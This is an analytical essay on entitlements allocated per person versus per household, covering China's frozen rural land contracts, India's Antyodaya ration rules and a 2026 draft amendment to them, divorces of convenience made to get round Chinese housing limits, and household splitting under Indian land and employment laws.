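Meitan is a county in Guizhou, a poor province in the south-west. By 1987, about 8% of its farmers were asking for the land to be divided again, according to a newspaper account of the county's reforms (Huang 2016, *贵州篇:农村产权制度改革的"贵州答卷*). County officials complained that each readjustment was expensive, cut the fields into smaller pieces and lowered output by unsettling farmers. That April they got permission to try a different rule, which became known as "more people, no more land; fewer people, no less land".

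Kung (2006), in *Do Secure Land Use Rights Reduce Fertility?*, puts the freeze at 20 years, though Kung and Shimokawa mention an initial period of 15 years in what appears to be the same experiment. The government also hoped couples would have fewer children once a child no longer brought more land.

The freeze fixed each household's land even if its size later changed. Three families from the imaginary village show how quickly their land per person could diverge. Each begins with two parents, two children and 6 mu. One has two daughters, one has a son and a daughter, and one has two sons. The three daughters marry sons of the other families and, following rural custom, move in with their husbands' families. Each new couple has two children, and all the grandparents are still alive.

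| Original children | People a generation later | Frozen land | Frozen land per person | Land after a readjustment by head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two daughters | 2 | 6 mu | 3.0 mu | 2 mu |
| A son and a daughter | 6 | 6 mu | 1.0 mu | 6 mu |
| Two sons | 10 | 6 mu | 0.6 mu | 10 mu |

With readjustment, each of the 18 people has 1 mu. Under the freeze, the couple whose daughters left have five times as much per person as the family with two sons. If those sons set up separate households, they must divide the 6 mu between them, much as heirs divide a branch's share. Splitting the household brings no extra farmland, whereas some Chinese couples have divorced to gain more from housing schemes.

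The table also shows that readjustment especially rewarded families for having sons. A son eventually brought in land for his wife and children, while the family lost a daughter's share when she left.

Kung tested whether the freeze had reduced births. He took two children as the norm in rural China and asked what made couples want a third. He concluded that the reason was a strong preference for sons, which neither secure land rights nor the state's family-planning policy could curb.

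This is the most direct evidence on whether the promise of land led people to have children, and it suggests that land mattered little. Parents still wanted sons after the freeze, when a son no longer brought in land. But the finding comes from one county, and it concerns couples who wanted a son badly enough to defy the birth limits. Those couples were the least likely to change their minds over a mu or so of land. Couples who were unsure about a second child may have been easier to influence.

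### Renting instead of readjusting

The experiment had a clearer effect on renting. Kung found that it stimulated an active land market, since a family that had outgrown its fields could no longer expect the village to give it more. In the example, the family of ten could rent from the couple whose daughters had left. The land would again go to people who could use it, but the couple would collect rent on fields the village would once have taken from them without compensation.

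Kung and Shimokawa's survey of other provinces fits this account. Only 7.6% of households that had been through four or more partial readjustments rented land from others, compared with 25.4% of those that had been through four or more full ones. They argue that a partial readjustment gives growing families land they would otherwise have to rent, while a full one gives equal plots to good and bad farmers, who then have to trade land among themselves. Stopping partial readjustments should therefore increase renting, as the freeze did in Meitan, while stopping full ones could reduce it.

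Huang cites Shao Xiazhen, a population researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who believes the freeze sped up the move out of farming, especially among families short of land. These families had to make up the lost income, and many left to work in towns.

### Land per person in three Guizhou villages

In *Does "no increase nor reduce" land model take account of justice?* (2012), Fan, Li and Chen measured how unequal land had become under the freeze. Using a 2010 survey of every household in three Guizhou villages, they found a Gini coefficient of 0.52 for land per person.

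A Gini coefficient of 0 means that everyone has the same amount, and one close to 1 means that one person has nearly everything. Twice the coefficient is the average gap between the holdings of two people picked at random, as a fraction of the mean holding. At 0.52, the average gap is slightly larger than the mean. For example, a village has a coefficient of 0.52 if 24% of the people share 76% of the land equally and everyone else shares the remainder equally. Each person in the first group then has about ten times as much land as each person in the second.

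The villages in Kung and Shimokawa's survey were much more equal. Their Gini coefficients averaged 0.21 or 0.22 just before a readjustment, when the gaps should have been widest. A full readjustment then lowered the figure by about a quarter, and a partial one by a fifth.

In the three Guizhou villages, larger households had less land per person, and families that had gained members by marriage since the freeze had markedly less per person. Both results are to be expected under the rule. But households with political influence in the village had more land per person, which the rule does not explain.

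The freeze alone probably did not produce a Gini of 0.52. The three families in the table start equal and then change size greatly, yet the coefficient for their 18 members is only 0.30. Reaching 0.52 would take larger demographic changes or some other source of inequality, such as an uneven first division or favours for the well connected. A survey from a single year can't separate these causes, and Guizhou's hills may have made equal division harder from the start. There is good evidence for Fan and colleagues' more modest conclusion that inheritance and families' own restraint in having children were not enough to keep land per person even roughly equal.

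### From county trial to national rule

The central government began promoting Meitan's rule in 1993. Most places followed it, according to *承包地是否调整应尊重村民意愿* (Chen and Liao 2019), a field report arguing that villagers should decide whether to readjust land. Some villages kept readjusting by vote of the village assembly, commonly with a small readjustment every three years and a large one every five.

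The main statute, the National People's Congress' Rural Land Contracting Law (*中华人民共和国农村土地承包法*, amended 2018), now leaves villages little room to readjust land. It makes the household the party to the contract and gives its members equal rights in the land. During the contract, the village may not take land back or readjust it. It may move fields between individual households only in special circumstances, such as severe damage from a natural disaster, and the statute doesn't list births or marriages among them. Even then, two-thirds of the villagers' assembly or of the village representatives must agree, and the township and county governments must approve.

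New members can receive land from three sources: a reserve that the village set aside earlier, newly cleared fields, and land that other households have given up or lost. The reserve may not exceed 5% of the collective's farmland, and a village that has no reserve may not create one. In the village with 300 mu, the largest lawful reserve would be 15 mu, enough to give ten newcomers the original share of 1.5 mu each.

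Central policy has kept to the rule since then. In a 2019 directive, *中共中央 国务院关于保持土地承包关系稳定并长久不变的意见*, the CPC Central Committee and State Council told officials to help growing families who fall into hardship with training, jobs and social security instead of land. They justified the freeze on the grounds that frequent changes are disruptive and that farms would otherwise keep shrinking. By then the government had abandoned the one-child limit, and the directive does not mention reducing births. It also orders villages to take back a household's land once every member has died, but until then a sole survivor keeps the whole holding.

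### The renewal of the contracts

Most of the 30-year contracts expire between 2026 and 2028. The government has decided to extend them for another 30 years rather than count everyone again. A child born just after the contracts of the late 1990s were signed will be about 60 when the extensions run out.

In January 2026, pilot extensions covered seven whole provinces and more than 25 million households (Zhao, 2026, *China expands rural land contract extension pilot program*). A central guideline in March provided for pilots in 29 provincial-level regions that year. Villages should complete each extension within a year of the old contract's expiry (Zhao, 2026, *China issues further extension to rural land contracts*).

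The guideline allows small adjustments between individual households, but only where disaster or something similar has damaged the land and villagers generally want a change. Xiao Peng, a professor at China Agricultural University, says that farmers generally want stable contracts and that frequent redistribution discourages them from improving the soil (quoted in Hu and Zhao 2026, *如何稳妥有序推进延包试点？农民合法权益怎么保护？*). For households with too little land to live on, the guideline recommends a share of the collective's income, help finding work, or a publicly funded job.

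Chen and Liao heard a different view in the villages they visited. People complained that some households had land they didn't want or could no longer farm, while others wanted to farm but had none. Many who had kept the same plots since the first division had come to think of them as private property, and objected when the village needed a strip for a ditch or a road. Villagers also thought it unfair that newcomers got no land. These complaints come from field visits, so they don't show how many farmers would vote for a new division. Households that gain from the freeze would presumably vote against one.

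### Members, shares and women who marry

A person can now belong to a village collective without having any of its contracted land. The Law on Rural Collective Economic Organizations (National People's Congress, 2024), which took effect on 1 May 2025, sets national rules on membership. A collective must accept its members' children and should generally accept people who marry in. Members have equal rights, but a collective does not redivide its fields when someone joins.

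Collectives also own offices, cash and business property, which are easier to divide than fields. The 2025 law lets them turn the right to income from business property into shares for their members. Huang describes a similar scheme in Meitan, where the village of Maoba issued 4,138 shares in 2016, one for each inhabitant. Each household received a certificate for its shares, and Yuan Mingyong's family of eight received eight shares. Half of the income was to be paid as dividends, with at least 20% going into a reserve fund and at least 10% into a welfare fund. Meitan, which had stopped dividing farmland by head, thus began dividing other assets that way. If a village later fixes the number of shares, as some in Zhejiang and Guangdong have done to settle disputes, these become frozen shares too.

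Marriage causes the most trouble under a freeze. When villages readjusted regularly, a bride who moved to her husband's village could expect to lose her land at home and receive some in her new village. Under a freeze, she is unlikely to receive any there. The Contracting Law therefore forbids a woman's home village from taking back her land when she marries if she has received none in her new village, and it protects divorced and widowed women in a similar way. But since the contract belongs to the household, her parents or brothers usually go on farming the land, and she may have to ask them for her part of it. Under the 2026 guideline, officials are to make sure that these women don't end up landless and that nobody holds land in both villages.

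Readjustment did not always protect women either. Yang Zhijun's village in Inner Mongolia voted to end her membership because she had married, and she lost the land it had allocated to her and her daughter in 1985, two years before the Meitan experiment began. She spent nearly four decades trying to recover her rights, according to Sixth Tone's *China Enacts Landmark Law to Safeguard Rural Women's Land Rights*. Villages have also refused such women housing plots and compensation for land taken by the state.

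The 2025 law bars collectives from infringing a woman's rights because she is single, married, divorced or widowed, or because her household has no men, and it lets prosecutors sue on the public's behalf when a collective does. Experts told Liang of the South China Morning Post that the wording was still ambiguous enough for rural authorities to manipulate. Even a village that applies the law honestly may have little to give a new wife. She becomes a member and can claim a share of whatever the collective distributes from then on, but she gets a field of her own only if there is land left in the reserve or another household gives up its land.

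## Ration cards in India

China divided farmland first by headcount and then by household. India uses both methods at once to distribute grain. *The National Food Security Act, 2013*, published by the Ministry of Law and Justice, entitles each of the poorest households to a flat ration, and a much larger group of households to a ration for every member. In June 2026 the government proposed giving the poorest households a ration per person too, up to a ceiling. It said large families were getting too little grain per head, but its proposal would not give any large family more.

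### Two rations under one Act

A household collects its grain from a licensed shop by showing a ration card. Most cardholders belong to *priority households*, which receive 5 kg of rice, wheat or coarse grain per member each month. The poorest hold cards under Antyodaya Anna Yojana, a scheme the government started in December 2000 and Parliament later wrote into the National Food Security Act. An Antyodaya household receives 35 kg a month, whatever its size. The Act set low prices for the grain, but both groups now get it free, according to Daily Excelsior's *Scope to add 1.95 cr beneficiaries under food law*.

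| People in the household | Antyodaya: kg per person | Priority: kg per household |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 15 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 20 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 25 |
| 6 | 5.8 (below 7) | 30 |
| 7 | 5.0 (below 7) | 35 |
| 8 | 4.4 (below 5) | 40 |
| 9 | 3.9 (below 5) | 45 |
| 10 | 3.5 (below 5) | 50 |

Someone living alone on an Antyodaya card gets ten times as much grain as each member of a family of ten on the same kind of card. Antyodaya and priority households of seven get equal rations. Above that size, an Antyodaya household gets less than a priority household with the same number of people, although the state has classed it as poorer. An Antyodaya family of eight would get 5 kg more a month if it were reclassified as a priority household.

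The flat ration is easier to defend given the people it was meant for. Under the scheme's guidelines, states are to include landless labourers and similar groups, as well as households headed by widows, by disabled people and by people over 60 who have no assured means of support. Many of these households are small, and they have few sources of income. A flat ration is also simple to run, because officials don't have to record births and deaths, and every cardholder knows how much grain the shopkeeper owes her.

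The Act does not define a household. It makes the eldest adult woman the head for the ration card and leaves the states to identify the households, using central guidelines for Antyodaya households and their own guidelines for the rest.

The two groups together may cover up to 75% of India's rural population and 50% of its urban population. The central government sets a percentage for each state and applies it to the latest published census, which is still that of 2011, so the number of people each state can cover is fixed. Priority households receive grain by head, but a household with a new baby is entitled to another 5 kg only if its state has a place free.

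These rules govern large sums. PRS Legislative Research's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* puts the food department's budget at about 2.35 trillion rupees, or 4.4% of planned central government spending.

### Seven kilograms each, up to 35

*Inviting Comments on the Draft National Food Security (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (Department of Food and Public Distribution, 2026) proposes giving each member of an Antyodaya household 7 kg a month, up to a maximum of 35 kg per household. Priority households would stay on 5 kg per person.

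| People in the household | Now | Under the draft | Change | Draft ration per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 kg | 7 kg | −28 kg | 7.0 kg |
| 2 | 35 kg | 14 kg | −21 kg | 7.0 kg |
| 3 | 35 kg | 21 kg | −14 kg | 7.0 kg |
| 4 | 35 kg | 28 kg | −7 kg | 7.0 kg |
| 5 | 35 kg | 35 kg | none | 7.0 kg |
| 6 | 35 kg | 35 kg | none | 5.8 kg |
| 8 | 35 kg | 35 kg | none | 4.4 kg |
| 10 | 35 kg | 35 kg | none | 3.5 kg |

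No household can gain, because the proposed ceiling is the same as the present ration. Households of one to four people would lose between 7 and 28 kg a month, and households of five or more would get what they get now.

The department justifies the change in its notice by saying that small Antyodaya households receive more grain per person than large ones, and that large ones can receive less per person than priority households. It aims to remove these inequities, allocate grain more rationally and match it better to nutritional needs.

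The draft would reduce inequality among Antyodaya households, but only by cutting the larger amounts. A person living alone now gets ten times as much as a member of a household of ten, and under the draft would get twice as much. The draft would not address the department's other complaint, since a member of a household of eight would still get 4.4 kg, less than someone in a priority household.

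In a written reply to the upper house of Parliament on 4 August, Nimuben Jayantibhai Bambhaniya, a junior food minister, reported that 2,681,565 Antyodaya households had more than five members and so received less than 7 kg per person. Those with more than seven members received less than 5 kg per person. She cited these variations as a reason to re-examine the system (The Pioneer, *Govt receives 108 comments on draft Bill to change AAY foodgrain entitlement*, 2026). The draft would not give any of these households any more grain, yet Outlook Business' *Govt Proposes Per-Person 7kg Ration for AAY Households* (2026) described it as a way to correct inequities faced by larger poor families.

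The department's argument about nutrition is stronger. Activists quoted in the press accept that 7 kg a month meets the Indian Council of Medical Research's recommendation for an adult's cereals. A widow living alone gets five times that amount, more than she can eat. The surplus is useful to her mainly to sell, exchange or share, so the flat ration works partly as a small income. A government could reasonably prefer to pay her a pension and give her less grain, but under the draft she would get nothing in return for the 28 kg she would lose. If nutritional need sets the ration at 7 kg a person, a household of eight needs 56 kg rather than 35.

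### Objections from parties, states and campaigners

The Communist Party of India (Marxist) demanded that the government withdraw the bill. According to The Pioneer's *CPI(M) slams Union Government over proposed NFSA amendment* (2026), the party argued that large households would gain nothing, while widows, elderly couples, disabled people, tribal families and landless labourers would bear the losses. The first claim is plainly right. The second depends on how many people in these groups live in small households. Widows and elderly couples are likely to, but this is less certain for landless labourers. An elderly couple living alone would lose 21 of their 35 kg, or 60%.

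The party also said the bill penalizes southern states, where family planning has succeeded and families are smaller. The Wire reported that Anuradha Talwar of the Right to Food Campaign warned of a "North-South divide". Kerala's food minister, Anoop Jacob, said his government would write to oppose the change. In June 2026, a headline in the Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam put the number of people affected in Kerala at 1.833 million.

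Tamil Nadu's chief minister, C. Joseph Vijay, asked Prime Minister Narendra Modi to keep 35 kg for every family, as Jayakumar and Sekar (2026) reported in *Vijay Writes To PM On Food Security Bill*. The state has about 1.864 million Antyodaya cards. About 1.575 million of them, or 85%, belong to families with fewer than five members, according to Shankar IAS Parliament's *The National Food Security Act (NFSA) 2013*, a briefing for civil-service candidates. DT Next's *Left parties oppose proposed amendment of food security* quotes an estimate that the state's monthly supply would fall from 65,261 tonnes to 42,040, a loss of 36%. (Jayakumar and Sekar give 42,040 tonnes as the size of the fall. That must be a slip, because it would leave an average of 12.5 kg per card, less than a couple would receive.)

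Even the smaller estimate of the loss, about 23,000 tonnes, may be too high. DT Next reports that nearly 7 million people are on these cards. If the families of five or more have five or six members on average, the other families must average about 3.4, and the loss would be roughly 17,000 tonnes, still more than a quarter of the state's Antyodaya grain.

Whether this is a penalty depends on the starting point. The flat ration has always given states with small families more grain per person, so a northern politician might see the change as overdue. That argument would be more persuasive if the grain went to large families in the north, but the bill as drafted takes grain from small families without giving any of it to large ones.

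The economist Dipa Sinha concluded that a ration per person should have no ceiling. Shagun (2026) reports in *India’s poorest ration-card holders may see cereal quota tied to family size* that other experts also objected to the ceiling because it would still disadvantage families of more than five.

Removing it might not cost more than the present system. A household of seven would gain 14 kg, the same amount a household of three would lose. The extra grain would total about 18,800 tonnes a month if all 2,681,565 larger households had six members, and about 37,500 tonnes if they averaged seven. Cuts to small households in Tamil Nadu alone would supply between 17,000 and 23,000 tonnes. Small households elsewhere would also lose grain, so the savings across India could probably supply all the extra grain.

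The ceiling limits what a household can gain by adding false names to its card, a use not mentioned in the department's notice. Without it, every extra name would bring the household another 7 kg, however many names the card already listed.

Campaigners wanted the ceiling removed, and some also asked for 14 kg per person. Others asked for pulses and cooking oil as well as grain, pointing out that the recommended 7 kg assumes people can afford other foods, which Antyodaya families often cannot.

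### Where the bill stands

The draft had not reached Parliament by early December 2026. The department took public comments until 13 July and received 108. It also sent the draft to the state governments. Kashmir Life's *Draft NFSA Amendment Bill Proposes 7 kg Foodgrain Per AAY Beneficiary* (2026) reports that the government, in a reply to Parliament on 28 July, gave no state-by-state assessment of the effects and did not say whether it would change or withdraw the bill. The government promised "consultation, dialogue and consensus-building" in both that reply and the one in August.

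The Week's *From FCRA to Vande Mataram* (2026) did not list the bill for the July and August session. Deccan Chronicle's *Centre to Introduce Three Bills In Lok Sabha on Nov. 30* (2026) did not include it among the three that ministers planned to introduce that day. The winter session opens on 21 December and lasts ten days (Outlook India, *Parliament To Meet For 10 Days In Winter Session From Dec 21*). The flat ration of 35 kg remains in force until Parliament acts.

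### Too many cards

Both rations depend on an accurate register, and India's was inaccurate when the Act took effect. In 2013 state governments reported 111.2 million cards for poor families, including Antyodaya households, while the central government estimated that there were 65.2 million such families. The states had therefore issued 46 million (71%) more cards than the estimated number of families.

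Much of this excess may not have been fraud. The estimate applied poverty rates from 1993–94 to a population projection for 2000, so it was well out of date. States also used their own, often looser, definitions of poverty. Some of the 46 million cards were duplicates or belonged to people who did not exist, but others belonged to real families, including poor ones whom the estimate had missed. The two totals are not enough to work out how many cards were of each kind.

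Before the Act, ordinary poor households could also get up to 35 kg of grain per card, whatever their size, so a second card could double a family's grain. But the central government supplied grain for only 65.2 million families. A state that had issued more cards than its share of that total had to find the extra grain itself or give each family less, so false cards could reduce the grain that honest families received.

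Under the Act, priority households get 5 kg of grain for each person listed. A second card therefore no longer brings in grain unless it lists people, and a false name on the existing card brings in just as much. Antyodaya households get 35 kg per card however many people it lists, so adding a false name gains them nothing, but a false card still brings in 35 kg. A real family that divides in two may also get a second card, which brings in another 35 kg.

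The 2026 draft would change these incentives again. An Antyodaya household with fewer than five members would get 7 kg more grain for each additional name. A widow living alone could keep her 35 kg by registering four relatives who live elsewhere. She has no reason to do this now, but some people in her position would probably try it if they lost four-fifths of their grain. Officials now need only establish that the household exists and qualifies, but they would have to start checking who lives there.

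### Cancelled cards

The main tool for finding false entries is Aadhaar, a national identity number linked to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. The Act calls for its use in the ration system. Officials can spot the same number on two cards, and shops can check a customer's fingerprint before handing over grain.

In November 2020 the food ministry announced that states had cancelled 43.9 million "bogus" or ineligible cards since 2013, and by late 2024 it put the total at 58 million. These totals cannot show how common fraud was, because states also cancelled cards when the holders had died, moved away or become better off, and most of those cards were probably genuine when a state issued them. So although the first figure is close to the excess of 46 million, it does not show that the states had found and removed the false cards.

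Some cancellations took grain from families who needed it. In September 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in the eastern state of Jharkhand. Her family was very poor and had lost its ration because officials cancelled its card, which was not linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said Santoshi had starved, but the state government blamed malaria.

The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar measured the effect of such checks in the same state in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020). Their experiment covered areas with about 15 million beneficiaries, and the areas that introduced fingerprint checks first were chosen at random. The checks alone did not reduce theft from the system, but they cut the grain received by households that had not previously registered an Aadhaar number by about 10%. Later the state began to use the shops' electronic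 records to decide how much grain to send them. Theft then fell sharply, but genuine beneficiaries also received less.

Because the areas were chosen at random, the first result is strong evidence that fingerprint checks can exclude real people without catching many thieves. It also fits how the theft worked. A shopkeeper who gives a real customer 4 kg and records 5 does not need a false card, and checking her fingerprint does not stop him. The evidence on the later reform is weaker because the reform reached the whole state at about the same time, leaving no areas for comparison.

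The Act gives a family that loses its card some recourse. The state must publish its list of eligible households, so people can check whether they are on it. They can complain to a district officer and appeal to a state commission, and the government owes an allowance to anyone entitled to grain who does not receive it. But a family without a card must first prove that it is entitled to one, and it goes without free grain in the meantime.

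Cancelling cards should also make room for other people, since each state has a fixed number of places. States have been slow to fill them. ANI's *Panel Recommends Expanding Food Security Coverage, SMART-PDS* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee found nearly 7.9 million places vacant in July 2026. The committee urged states to add eligible households promptly, and recommended better verification and the removal of duplicates. In March the government had put the number of vacant places at 19.5 million. The two counts may refer to different dates, but both mean that millions of people could have joined without a change in the law.

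### Members missing from a card

A household can have a valid card that leaves out some of its members, such as a new baby, a bride who has just moved in or someone whose Aadhaar number doesn't match. How much grain it loses depends on the type of card. A priority household of five with two people missing from the card gets 15 kg instead of 25. An Antyodaya household in the same position still gets its full 35 kg, because its ration does not depend on who is listed.

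The draft bill would remove that protection from Antyodaya families of up to five, who would lose 7 kg for each missing name. A family of five with two members missing from its card would get 21 kg. Larger families would have some margin, since a family of eight with only five members listed would still reach the ceiling.

A family cannot always add a missing person to its card, even when it can prove that the person exists. A state that has filled all its places cannot lawfully add a child to a priority card until someone else leaves the list. The government has postponed the census due in 2021, so states with growing populations still have places based on a count taken 15 years ago. The Communist Party of India (Marxist) argues that this keeps millions of eligible people outside the system, and that the government should have expanded coverage before changing the Antyodaya ration. Unfilled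 places in some states suggest that slow administration is also to blame, at least there.

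## Splitting households to gain entitlements

An Indian family that splits into two households may qualify for a second ration card. Some families may split to get more grain, but others split because a son has married or two brothers have quarrelled, and their applications look the same. This makes it hard to measure how many families split to collect twice. Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese cities that limited how many homes a family could buy.

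### Divorcing to buy another home

Chinese cities began imposing these limits in 2010 to hold down prices, and they treated a married couple as a single buyer. Shanghai, for example, allowed a locally registered family two homes and a single person one, as Yicai Global's *Shanghai Axes Home-Buying Limit in Suburban Areas to Fuel Demand* explains. Two single people could therefore buy no more homes between them than a couple could, but divorce could still gain a couple a home because the city checked how many homes people owned only when they wanted to buy another. A couple with two homes could put both in the husband's name and divorce. The wife, who now owned nothing, could buy a third home, and they could then remarry and keep all three.

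Sixth Tone's *China Finds a Culprit for Runaway House Prices* describes two Shanghai couples who tried this in 2020. Xu Qingran (a pseudonym) divorced in September, got the title to the family's third home in mid-January and remarried the next day. She wanted a safe investment and a flat that would get her daughter into a good middle school. Wu Xin and her husband had two sons and felt obliged to provide each with a flat by the time he was old enough to marry. They divorced late in the year and entered a lottery with nearly 2,600 people for 200 new flats, but did not win one.

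Divorce could also lower a buyer's deposit and interest rate. According to the BBC's *Why are some of China's happy couples getting divorced?*, a first-time buyer in Shanghai put down a 30% deposit and paid a discounted interest rate, while a couple buying a second home had to put down between 50% and 70%. On a 5 million yuan flat, a newly divorced wife who counted as a first-time buyer would need 1 to 2 million yuan less for the deposit.

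Mother Jones' *Fake Divorces and Housing Bubbles* (2010) quotes a lawyer in Chongqing who, within two weeks of new lending rules, gained 16 clients seeking a divorce to get a better loan. In a poll by a local newspaper, 78% of respondents disapproved of the practice. Attitudes may have softened since. Xu at first kept her divorce secret because it felt indecent, but by 2021 her relatives thought she had been smart. In the most extreme case that Sixth Tone reports, a family in Zhejiang province divorced and remarried 23 times in a month to claim more compensation from a resettlement project.

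### How many couples did it?

China Daily's *To have and to hold, at least until real estate do us part* (2017) reports official figures of 97,600 divorces in Beijing in 2016, 73% more than in 2014, and 22,607 remarriages, up 131%. China Daily doesn't say whether these couples remarried their former spouses, but Global Times says they did. The purchase limits were several years old by 2014, so their introduction cannot explain the rise, although soaring prices made it more profitable to get round them. Divorce may also have increased for unrelated reasons.

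The percentages imply about 41,000 more divorces than in 2014 and about 13,000 more remarriages. Even if every extra remarriage ended a divorce of convenience, that would account for less than a third of the extra divorces. Some couples would have remarried later, and some may have meant to and never did. Still, 22,607 couples is a small number in a city of more than 21 million people, given how much money was at stake. Many families could not have afforded another home, so the share would be higher among those who could.

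In *Housing market regulations and strategic divorce propensity in China*, Alm, Lai and Li (2021) tried to isolate the effect of the rules. They used internet searches for words related to divorce and marriage in 32 major cities from 2009 to 2016, because divorce records do not show why a couple divorced. Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in searches in cities that adopted regulations with the change over the same period in cities that did not. If searches rose by 30% in the first group and 10% in the second, for example, they would attribute 20 percentage points of the rise to the regulations.

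The paper found that the regulations made couples significantly more likely to divorce strategically. The increase was smaller in cities with more men per woman and in cities with stronger Confucian traditions. Perhaps husbands are warier of a temporary divorce where their wives would have many other suitors.

The comparison assumes that searches in the two groups of cities would otherwise have followed the same trend. This may not be true, because cities tended to impose limits when their prices were rising fast, and a property boom might make couples think about divorce for other reasons. Alm and colleagues provide good evidence that the rules pushed some couples towards divorce, but not everyone who searches goes on to divorce, so the rise in searches can't be used to work out how many couples did. Estate agents told Sixth Tone that such divorces had become common in Shanghai, especially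 since 2015, but one with 15 years' experience could not say what share of buyers had done it.

### Counting a couple's homes after the divorce

Cities responded with look-back rules, under which officials or lenders consider what a couple owned before they divorced. Beijing first applied one to mortgages in 2017, looking back one year. Caixin's *Beijing cracks down on fake divorces spurred by property buying frenzy* (2017) quotes regulators who worried that these divorces were weakening the housing rules and could lead to property disputes and make borrowers less able to repay.

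Nanjing and Shenzhen restricted home purchases by recently divorced people in the second half of 2020. In January 2021 Shanghai began requiring anyone who had divorced within the past three years to get approval before buying, so that officials could examine what the person had owned. Beijing's 2021 rule was stricter. Caixin's *Beijing Scraps Homebuying Curbs on Divorcees in Further Easing Move* (2024) reports that people who had owned two homes during their marriage could not buy another for three years after divorcing.

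The rule worked on Wu. She would have had to stay divorced for another two years and nine months, so she decided to remarry at once. Its effect on the whole market is harder to judge. One large agency's sales of second-hand flats in Shanghai fell by 26% in the first week, but a week is a short period, the city had tightened its sales tax rules at the same time, and buyers may have hurried to complete their purchases beforehand.

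The two largest cities have since dropped these rules. Beijing ended its three-year ban in March 2024, and Shanghai stopped counting a divorced couple's former homes from 28 May that year, under a government notice. The property market had slumped, and the cities wanted more buyers. By August 2025, according to Yicai Global, only Shenzhen and the central districts of Beijing and Shanghai still limited purchases, so a look-back rule would have served no purpose elsewhere.

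The remaining limits are looser. In April 2026 Shenzhen let eligible households buy one more home in its core districts (Caixin, *Shenzhen further eases homebuying rules as prices keep falling*, 2026). By August all four of China's largest cities had relaxed their rules over the previous few months (Wang, *Top cities ease rules for home purchases*, 2026). In Beijing, an eligible family from elsewhere can have one home inside the Fifth Ring Road, or two if it has at least two children, and any number outside it (China Economic Review, *Beijing eases housing restrictions to stabilize property sector*, 2026). Locally registered families with two or more children can buy up to three inside the ring (China Daily, *Beijing makes it easier for families to buy property*).

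A couple at the limit in central Beijing could therefore gain by divorcing again, and no three-year ban would stop them. They have less reason to, since homes outside the ring are unrestricted and buyers can no longer count on rising prices. Letting larger families buy an extra home also removes one honest motive for splitting, since Wu could then have bought a flat for her second son without a divorce.

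### Dividing the family farm

Indian states capped the amount of farmland a family could hold and redistributed the excess to people with little or none. Suppose the cap is 15 acres and a landowner with two grown sons has 40. The state can take 25 acres if the three count as one family, but nothing if they register as three families with a little over 13 acres each.

The register looks the same whether the family has actually divided or only done so on paper. If the sons have moved out and run their own farms, the largest holding in the village has shrunk from 40 acres to 13, which partly achieves the law's purpose, though the landless get none of the land. If the division exists only on paper, the father still controls all 40 acres.

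Pranab Bardhan, Michael Luca, Dilip Mookherjee and Francisco Pino studied landholding in West Bengal from 1967 to 2004, when the average household's land shrank substantially. The first version of their work, *Evolution of Land Distribution in West Bengal 1967-2004* (2011), found that land also became less equally distributed within villages, mainly because small landowners' households kept dividing and more families ended up with no land. For example, if a couple with one acre has two sons and one of them keeps the acre, the other may start a landless household. The division of large landowners' households, by contrast, reduced inequality.

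Land reform accounted for much less of the change. West Bengal gave land titles to poor families and, in a programme called Operation Barga, registered sharecroppers to make their tenancies more secure. Bardhan and colleagues concluded that the equalising effects of these reforms and of land sales were "dwarfed" by those of immigration and the division of small holdings.

The versions were less consistent about Operation Barga. The May 2011 version found that the programme reduced inequality indirectly, because large landowning households divided more often and small ones less often. The October 2011 version found no significant reduction. The final 2014 article again found that the programme had lowered inequality through its effects on household division and land sales, but that population growth had outweighed this reduction. It also found that the land titles reduced landlessness, though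 some went to the wrong people. In all the versions, demographic change was more important than the reforms.

Not all of this household division was a way round the ceiling. The researchers asked families to recall how their households and land had changed, so they were mostly measuring real divisions. A landowner who transferred fields to his sons on paper but went on farming them could easily have appeared in the data as an undivided household. The small landowners whose divisions contributed most to inequality were well below any ceiling, so splitting could not have saved them any land. Large landowners did have a motive to avoid the ceiling, but they also had sons who wanted farms of their own, and Operation Barga was affecting them at the same time. The study shows that household division can reshape a whole state's landholdings, and that most of the effect can come from families with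 no entitlement to gain by splitting.

### A hundred days of work per household

India's National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005 promised each rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. It defined a household as relatives who normally lived together and shared meals, or who held a common ration card. Three married brothers in one household therefore shared 100 days, but could get up to 300 in total if they formed separate households.

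*Move to include more families under NREGA* (Menon, 2008) describes a government plan to replace the household with the nuclear family in the Act. The scheme's guidelines already defined a household as parents, their children and anyone who depended on the head of the family, and said that a single person could also qualify. But local officials generally followed the Act and issued one job card per household, so a widow or married son who lived with relatives could not get a separate card.

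An expert group set up in April 2008 proposed a new definition, but the law ministry sent its report back because the Act promised work to households. The rural development minister, Raghuvansh Prasad Singh, saw no urgency because he had been telling the states that every nuclear family was already entitled to a card. Aruna Roy, who had led the campaign for the law, also thought it needed no amendment. The economist Jean Drèze pointed out that people followed the Act, whatever the guidelines said. A national council he belonged to had decided to reconcile the Act and the guidelines by adopting the nuclear family as the unit, but the government had not made the change.

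Supporters of the change argued that it would cost little because few households used all 100 days; the average in 2007–08 was 42. If each card allows 100 days, a second card helps only a household that wants more than 100. (Menon also writes that 42% of workers received the full 100 days, which must be a slip, because everyone else would then have had almost no work.) A projection printed with the article doubled the number of cards to 100 million and the cost to 320 billion rupees. That would require every household to get a second card and work as many days on it as on the first, which is hard to believe when households averaged only 42 of the 100 days they already had.

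The supporters' argument is weaker, though, if officials ration the work. Suppose a village has 1,000 days of work for 40 cards and gives each card 25 days. A family that obtains a second card gets nearly 50 days, although nobody is near the limit. The government pays no more than before, so the family's extra days come from its neighbours.

On 21 December 2025 the President approved a successor law, VB–G RAM G, which raises the guarantee to 125 days but still gives it to the household. The three brothers would have 125 days between them if they lived together and 375 if they lived apart. The law also requires states to suspend the work for 60 days a year during the busiest farming seasons, according to Mithun MK's *More days on paper, less work in reality*.

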